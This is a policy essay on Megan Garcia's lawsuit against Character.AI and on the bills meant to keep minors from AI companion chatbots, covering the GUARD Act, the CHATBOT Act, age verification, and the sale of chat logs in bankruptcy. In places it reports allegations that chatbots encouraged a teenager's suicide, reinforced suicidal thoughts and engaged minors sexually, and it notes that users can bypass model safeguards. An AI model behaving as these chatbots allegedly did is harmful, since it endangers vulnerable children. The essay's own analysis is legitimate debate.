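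FIRE's concern is reasonable. If a chatbot's words were never speech, a government could forbid chatbots to criticise it, and adults who wanted to read the criticism would have no First Amendment claim. In response, Jain told the legal news service MLex that chatbots produce words without the "expressive intent" behind a book or a song. This is awkward for her side because Garcia's lawyers also argued that the characters' words came from the company and not from users, which makes the company look more like a speaker. They could reply that a manufacturer is responsible for what its machine does, whether or not it meant to express anything.

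Garcia's reply is that Congress should rule out free speech as "a defense for child exploitation", which avoids the question of what counts as speech. She has good legal support on sexually explicit messages, since the Supreme Court held in *Ginsberg v. New York* (1968) that states may keep some sexual material from minors even if adults have a right to it. But in *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association* (2011), the Court struck down a California law against selling violent video games to minors, so protecting children does not always justify restricting speech. A ban on non-explicit romance or flattery would be more open to challenge under that precedent than a duty to check ages or offer a reporting button.

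### Testing, state law and criminal liability

Garcia asked Congress to require safety testing, but she did not say in her testimony who should run the tests or what result should block a release. Her lawyers were more specific in the complaint, where they wanted the company to monitor and retrain any model that repeatedly generated self-harm content before using it in chats again. A testing requirement would need to cover updates as well as launches, since a new version can behave differently from the one that passed.

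A testing requirement would also correct a bad incentive. A company that looks for dangers and finds them creates evidence that it knew about them, which a plaintiff can use against it. Without a legal duty to test, it may be safer not to look. Disclosure raises the same problem, because outsiders usually learn of a company's internal research only through leaks or lawsuits. Garcia does not call for publication of that research in the six requests in her testimony, but she does ask Congress to continue investigating the industry's "business practices and incentives".

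She also asked Congress to protect state product liability and consumer protection law, which Congress can override, or preempt. Her own lawsuit relied on Florida law, and a federal court heard it only because the parties came from different states. A federal statute shielding AI companies from such claims could have ended the lawsuit at the start. A narrower federal bar on state AI rules might leave ordinary product liability alone but cancel laws such as California's SB 243, which Garcia campaigned for. Companies can fairly object that 50 sets of rules are expensive to follow, but that is a better argument for a strong national standard than for removing state rules before one exists.

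At the press conference on the GUARD Act on 28 October 2025, Garcia went beyond civil lawsuits and raised criminal culpability. The Senate bill would bar minors from AI companions and includes criminal penalties. Criminal liability would need much stronger evidence than her lawsuit did, since prosecutors must prove guilt beyond reasonable doubt and usually have to show a guilty state of mind. Her case came closest to criminal law in a negligence claim based on a Florida law that makes it a crime to simulate sexual activity online for a viewer under 16. Judge Conway let the claim proceed, but mainly because neither side had properly argued whether the characters' messages fitted the law.

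### Access to a child's messages

Garcia says a trade-secrets claim kept her from reading her son's last messages. That complaint is separate from the argument about design, and it led her to ask Congress to guarantee parents access to "their own children's data".

A trade secret is information that is valuable because competitors do not have it. A chat log might reveal something about how a model behaves, so the company's trade-secret claim is not absurd for the chatbot's half of a conversation, but it is very hard to defend for what Sewell wrote himself. A court could let a parent read the messages if she agreed not to publish them, which would protect most of what a competitor might want.

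Her wording also covers living children, who have their own privacy interests. A rule limited to children who have died would avoid most of that problem and would still have covered her case.

Character.ai's bankruptcy has since raised the question of who else may obtain users' chats, which can change hands if the court agrees. In *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction*, the company denies selling data "to a data buyer" but confirms that chat histories will move to the new owner with the platform. Rijo (2026) reports in *Character.ai's $10m sale hinges on moving chats without further consent* that the buyer's original deal depended on a court order allowing this without asking users for consent again. KQED's *Your Chatbot Just Went Bankrupt. What Happens Now to Your User Data?* (2026) reports that Disney's licence does not include the chats.

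Smalley's *DOJ raises privacy concerns over potential sale of Character.AI chats* (2026) reports that the Justice Department's bankruptcy office called the company's privacy policy "ambiguous". The office also quoted a character telling a user that it would share nothing without "explicit permission". An independent privacy ombudsman is now advising the court. Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Chat Logs Sale* (2026) reports that 42 attorneys general have objected to the sale, which involves chats from more than 21 million US accounts.

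Sewell would be 17 now, so the exclusion of under-18s from the sale should cover his account if the company still has it under his real age. The announcement does not explain what happens to chats that a user who is now 18 wrote at 15, or to the chats of children who registered as adults. The sale also includes the company's models, and excluding chats would not remove their influence from models already trained on them. Jones writes that it is unknown whether the company still has Sewell's conversations or used them to train its models. The attorneys general have asked the judge to exclude models trained on certain sensitive data, which is close to what Garcia's lawyers sought in 2024. Garcia does not appear to have commented publicly on the sale.

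### A settlement without a verdict

The settlement ended Garcia's chance to prove her allegations in court. After the May 2025 order, her lawyers wanted to question executives at Character Technologies and Google about what they had known and when, according to MLex. A trial could have made their answers public. Without one, her claims about what the companies knew remain the least tested part of her argument. Other judges can still use the order as an example, but they do not have to follow it.

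The lawsuits may still have changed the company's behaviour by making its business more expensive. In a sworn declaration reported by KQED, chief executive Colin Adams listed high legal costs, investors' concern about litigation and the struggle to become profitable among the reasons for the bankruptcy. He also said that 46 states and territories were investigating the company. The cost of being sued is a deterrent for other start-ups, but a crude one, because it doesn't depend on a finding about which design was unsafe.

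It is a weaker deterrent for the people Garcia considers most responsible. Both founders had returned to Google before she sued, and the settlement's terms are not public. Other cases could still produce the findings that hers did not. The Kentucky Attorney General's *Complaint* names the company and both founders as defendants, and a state can pursue a public ruling even when a grieving family has good reasons to settle.

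## Age verification and the move toward barring minors

About a week after she sued, Garcia told CNN, "I wish that children weren't allowed on Character.AI" (Duffy, *‘There are no guardrails.’*). Her reason was that there were "no guardrails in place to protect them", which implies that proper guardrails might change her mind. She was expressing a wish about one app, not asking for a law.

Her complaint, filed the same month, did not go as far. Her lawyers asked for warnings that the product was "not suitable for minors" and listed restricting it to adults as only one of seven safer designs. With such a warning, families would still have to keep children off the app themselves. In mid-2025 Garcia campaigned for California's SB 243, which is written on the assumption that children will keep using companion chatbots.

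### Two statements on one day

In her written testimony to the Senate on 16 September 2025, Garcia asked for "clear age assurance", safety testing and crisis protocols. She did not say whether a company that knows a user is 14 should refuse the child or offer a milder version. Crisis protocols for children make sense only if some children can still use the chatbot.

Later that afternoon, Senator Katie Britt asked each witness to name the one thing they most wanted from AI companies or Congress. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee transcript, Garcia first asked for testing before release and for a law forcing companies to publish their research. She then said that chatbot technology "in its current form" was not safe for children, and called for proper age checks so that under-18s "do not have access to chatbots".

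Garcia's answer went further than her written requests in one way, because "chatbots" includes general assistants such as ChatGPT. Robbie Torney of Common Sense Media, answering the same question, asked for robust age assurance and a narrower ban, "no AI companions for minors". But Britt had run out of time and the witnesses were answering briefly, so Garcia may not have chosen the broader word deliberately. Her condition "in its current form" could also allow children back once someone has shown that a product is safe.

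Garcia's written answers to Senator Booker, from October 2025 or later, were milder still. She wrote that companies should have to check ages by "reasonable and privacy preserving methods" and obtain verifiable parental consent before minors use products that nobody has independently found safe for them. Requiring parental consent implies that some minors could still use these products. Her lawyers signed the answers, which may explain some of the difference.

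### From the GUARD Act to the parents' letter

On 28 October 2025, Garcia appeared with senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal as they introduced the GUARD Act, a bill to ban AI companions for minors. Fox News' *Mother says AI chatbot encouraged 14-year-old son to commit suicide* reports that she spoke in support of the bill.

The next day, Character.AI announced that it would end open-ended chat for users under 18 by 25 November and limit their chat time until then, according to Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI to Ban Children From Talking to Its Chatbots* (2025). In NBC News' *Mom who sued Character.AI over son's suicide*, Garcia said the change came "about three years too late". The app had opened to the public about three years earlier, so in her view the company should have kept children out from the beginning. She also wanted proof that it could verify ages, and more openness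 about the data it had collected from minors. Her lawyer, Matthew Bergman, was warmer and said he and Garcia were "encouraged".

Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI Age Limit Sparks Doubt It Will Solve Chatbot Issues* quotes an emailed statement in which Garcia called Character.AI's age verification plan "meaningless without transparency of how this will be achieved".

In April 2026 Garcia and other parents wrote to the leaders of two Senate committees in support of the GUARD Act. Their letter, which Axios obtained and reported in *Grieving parents push Congress to crack down on AI chatbots*, contrasts the bill with "bare minimum safeguards" acceptable to the industry and with proposals that leave most of the work to parents and children. More than 400 parents signed it, according to the advocacy group Tech Oversight (2026), and Garcia attended the committee's vote. Her July 2026 interview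 with CBN News was presented as a message to parents.

Garcia's opinion of whether children belong on these apps therefore changed little. But between July and October 2025, she went from asking lawmakers for rules on chatbots that children use to asking for a law keeping children away from some of them. She has not withdrawn her earlier requests, which would still matter under a ban because some children would get past the age check and others would use chatbots the ban did not cover.

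### How age checks work and fail

The simplest age check asks for a birth date, which a child can lie about. A company can instead estimate age from a user's behaviour or face, or verify it against an identity document. Character.AI told NBC News that it would combine its own estimation model with outside tools, and would send anyone whose age was still in doubt to Persona, an identity verification company.

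Estimation spares most adults from showing a document, but it makes errors in both directions. Suppose an app has a million users, of whom 100,000 are minors, and its model catches 90% of the minors while wrongly flagging 5% of the adults. It would miss 10,000 children and ask 45,000 adults for identification. A stricter setting would catch more children, but would also send more adults to the document check. (These numbers are invented. Character.AI's real error rates are what Garcia's demand for transparency would reveal.)

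Document checks give a more accurate age for the person named on the document, but a child can borrow a parent's card, use an older sibling's account, or move to a foreign app that ignores the rules.

The privacy risk of age verification falls largely on adults, who must prove that they are not children. It is unusually high for companion chatbots because the service may also hold users' most intimate conversations. Stored identity documents can also leak. In October 2025 the chat platform Discord disclosed that a breach at a contractor might have exposed photos of identity documents from about 70,000 users, which the contractor had used to review age appeals. One partial solution is for a phone's operating system or app store to check the document once and share with each app only whether the user is an adult.

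There is little public evidence on whether Character.AI's limit worked. In *Kids' Chatbot Secrets Now Have a Starting Bid*, Brinsa describes a test with a supposed 12-year-old, but the exchange closely matches one that ParentsTogether Action recorded before the limit, so it probably isn't evidence about the new age checks. To test the limit properly, researchers would open accounts, use them as teenagers do, and count how many could still chat freely.

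KQED's *AI Safety Expert Warns Parents to Watch Kids* reports that Jodi Halpern, a bioethics professor at UC Berkeley, warned before the limit took effect that teenagers who lose a companion too quickly might be susceptible to self-harm or suicide. That risk is a good reason to phase in a ban and offer support, but not to leave a harmful product in place.

### What the GUARD Act would do

Hawley's substitute text for the bill, the U.S. Senate's *GUARD Act* (2026), defines an AI companion as a chatbot that "simulates a sustained interpersonal relationship or emotional interaction" with the user. It must also do at least one of the following:

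- persistently express affection or attachment toward the user, or take part in exchanges involving the user's "emotional disclosures"
- keep up a persistent character and present itself as a sentient being, a fictional character or a social entity

Under the bill, a company offering a companion chatbot would have to require accounts. It would have to freeze all existing accounts on the day the law took effect and restore each one only after verifying that its user is an adult. A typed birth date would not be enough. The company would have to repeat the check periodically, though the bill sets no interval. It could collect only the data needed to verify age, could keep it no longer than necessary and could not sell or share it. Anyone found to be a minor would lose access to companions.

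Other provisions apply to all chatbots except those confined to a narrow purpose. Each chatbot would have to disclose at the start of every conversation that it is not human, and could not claim to be a licensed professional. It would be a crime, punishable by a fine of up to $250,000 per offence, to offer a chatbot knowing, or recklessly disregarding, that it engages minors in sexually explicit conduct or induces them to commit suicide, self-harm or violence. Breaking the rules on access or disclosure would carry a civil penalty of up to the same amount, and the US Attorney General and state attorneys general could sue. There would be no prison term, although Garcia usually compares the companies' conduct to that of an adult who "would be in prison".

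Accounts differ on the scope of the ban. Axios wrote that the bill would stop chatbots from interacting with anyone under 18, while *Senator Hawley’s GUARD Act to Protect Kids from AI Chatbots Passes Committee* (2026), from the senator's office, describes a ban on companion chatbots. The substitute text matches the office's description. It also requires age checks only for companion chatbots, whereas Fox News described the version introduced in October 2025 as requiring them for chatbot use in general.

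The bill is stricter than Garcia's condition, "in its current form", because it has no exception for a companion that passes a safety test. It is narrower than her answer to Britt, because a 12-year-old could still use a general assistant that did not count as a companion. It also omits some of her other requests. *Lawsuits Exposed How Chatbots Endanger Children* (Nhando, 2026) points out that the bill requires neither safety testing before release nor any action when a child expresses suicidal thoughts.

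The Senate Judiciary Committee approved the bill unanimously on 30 April 2026. *Reps. Foushee, Moore Introduce Bipartisan Bill Protecting Children from AI Companion Chatbots* (2026), from Representative Foushee's office, announced a House version the same day. The Senate bill was awaiting a full Senate vote in late May, and none appears to have taken place since.

The House passed a different package of online safety bills on 29 June. PYMNTS's *House Passes Bipartisan Children’s Online Safety Package, but Senate Divide Clouds Prospects* (2026) described the future of federal rules as unclear because the two chambers' versions differed. A Senate committee later advanced four proposals of its own, some about chatbots, and several senators called the House package "toothless", according to Law360's *Senate Version Of Kids' Online Safety Legislation Clears Panel*.

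### The CHATBOT Act and AB 1064

The main alternative in the Senate is the CHATBOT Act, which Ted Cruz, Brian Schatz and two other senators introduced in April 2026. It would require "family accounts", through which parents could manage and monitor their children's use, as the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cruz, Schatz, Curtis, Schiff Introduce New Bill Giving Parents Control* explains. Nhando compares it with the GUARD Act in detail:

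| | GUARD Act (2026 substitute) | CHATBOT Act |
|---|---|---|
| Children under 13 | No companions | Parent-managed account only |
| Teenagers aged 13 to 17 | No companions | Allowed with a parent's consent, which the parent can revoke |
| Age verification | Mandatory for companions | Not required |
| Limits on design | Mainly disclosures | Parental controls over screen time, notifications and rewards |
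| Criminal penalties | Fines of up to $250,000 per offence | None |
| Lawsuits by families | No new right to sue | Actual damages or up to $5,000 per violation |

The parents' letter did not name the CHATBOT Act, but its criticism of burdening parents applies to the act. Garcia had made the argument in more detail to Booker, writing that parents who block YouTube with Google's own control app may find that a game rated for four-year-olds links to the site. Brinsa also mentions a test of ChatGPT in which two of four linked parent accounts received no warning of deliberately high-risk conversations. However, the CHATBOT Act would also give families a new right to sue, which is closer to Garcia's own priorities.

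California considered a third approach in AB 1064, which would have barred companies from offering children companion chatbots that were foreseeably capable of certain harms, including encouraging self-harm and engaging in sexually explicit interactions. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 13 October 2025, the day he signed SB 243, writing that such broad restrictions might unintentionally amount to a total ban for minors. Of the three bills, AB 1064 best matches Garcia's condition, since a company could have admitted children by making its product safe enough. That standard might have been very hard to meet, however, because determined users can often bypass a language model's safeguards.

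### The case for exclusion

Garcia has never set out her case for exclusion step by step. The following is a reconstruction from her statements and those of her allies:

1. Companion chatbots in their current form can seriously harm children.
2. Nobody has shown that safeguards reliably prevent this harm.
3. Parents cannot supervise what they do not know about.
4. Children lose little by waiting until they are 18, or until a product has proved safe.
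5. Companies can check ages well enough, at an acceptable cost in privacy.
6. Companies should therefore keep minors out in the meantime.

The 2025 test results support the first two premises for Character.AI and Meta's assistant, though they do not show how often children come to harm. Torney told senators that only 37% of parents knew their children were using AI, which is evidence for the third premise.

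The fourth premise has the least evidence behind it. According to Keesing and Sunderland (2025), in *Critical Questions for Congress in Examining the Harm of AI Chatbots*, Common Sense Media found that about one in three teenagers relied on AI companions for social interaction or relationships. Garcia can cite this as a sign of how far the danger has spread, and her opponents as a sign of how much a ban would take away. It does not reveal whether those teenagers were better or worse off. (Torney told the Senate that three in four teenagers "are already using" companions, but that figure includes those who had tried one only once.)

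The argument for a ban is strongest as a rule about who should bear the risk while the evidence is missing. Some teenagers will miss a source of comfort or entertainment for a few years if a ban proves unnecessary, but some may die if a ban was needed and not imposed. This reasoning supports a pause with clear conditions for ending it better than a permanent ban.

### Objections and replies

The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a technology policy think tank, opposes both age verification and blanket bans. Ambrose (2026) argues in *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn't) Address Chatbot Safety for Children* that lawmakers are copying measures that failed on social media. Ambrose prefers parental controls, industry standards and safeguards against documented harms, so that children keep access to beneficial tools. Senator Curtis's office lists learning, research and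 creativity among the benefits in *Curtis, Colleagues Introduce Bill Giving Parents Control Over Kids' AI Chatbot Use*.

Those benefits are a stronger objection to Garcia's answer to Britt than to the GUARD Act, since a child can learn algebra without a companion chatbot. Matthew Raine made a similar point when he asked senators, "do we need youth companionship AI period?" Comfort for a lonely child is the hardest benefit to replace, and the evidence about it is poor on both sides.

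NetChoice (2026), a trade association that campaigns for free expression online, calls the GUARD Act an "identity verification and surveillance regime". Its complaint about "constant reverification" overstates the substitute text, which says "periodically", but repeated checks would still require companies to handle personal data repeatedly. NetChoice also objects on free-speech grounds, and minors have some constitutional right to receive lawful speech. A ban limited to companion chatbots would leave minors other sources of information, so this objection is stronger if the bill defines companions more broadly.

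Parents may favour something between the two Senate bills. In the National Parents Union's *NPU POLL* (2026), 79% of parents said minors should need a parent's permission to use a chatbot, and 85% wanted chatbots to alert parents when a child asks about harmful or illegal behaviour. The group campaigns for stricter rules, so its framing may have raised these figures. The CHATBOT Act relies on parental permission, so it would allow what the GUARD Act forbids. Supporters of parental authority also acknowledge that present controls fail. The America First Policy Institute's *Child Safety Through Parental Authority* (2026) describes a Texas family whose settings blocked apps rated above 12+ but allowed Character.AI, because Apple's store rated it 12+.

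### Three hard cases

The GUARD Act treats a 17-year-old writing a fantasy story with a chatbot character the same as a 10-year-old. Many 17-year-olds could manage this safely, and they would gain access on their next birthday without having learned anything about the risks. But the family of 17-year-old Amaurie Lacey alleges that ChatGPT reinforced his suicidal thoughts, so older teenagers are not clearly safe. Raine told the Senate he would not want a chatbot to speak to a 20-year-old the way it spoke to his son. That is an argument for changing the product for everyone, which an age limit does not do. Parental consent for 16- and 17-year-olds would be a reasonable compromise, and Garcia's answers to Booker are compatible with it.

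A homework assistant that remembers a pupil's mistakes is not a companion under the GUARD Act, because memory alone does not meet the definition. But if the pupil says she is terrified of failing and the assistant comforts her, night after night, that could count as emotional interaction involving her "emotional disclosures", even if the company never meant to build a companion. To avoid being covered by the law, the company might make the assistant colder or check everyone's age. But a definition that excluded such assistants would also miss cases like that of Adam Raine, who started using ChatGPT for homework and came to confide in it. McQue (2026) reports in *Google is helping write AI chatbot safety laws* that technology companies are trying to write state rules that exempt some of their key products.

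The CHATBOT Act is the easiest for a child to evade by lying about her age, because it protects only users whom the company has already identified as minors. To get around the GUARD Act, she would need an adult's credentials as well as a false birth date, which would probably stop many children who act on impulse but fewer determined ones. If she succeeds, the company will treat her as an adult, so she would lose any protection reserved for minors and depend on whatever crisis response the chatbot gives adults.
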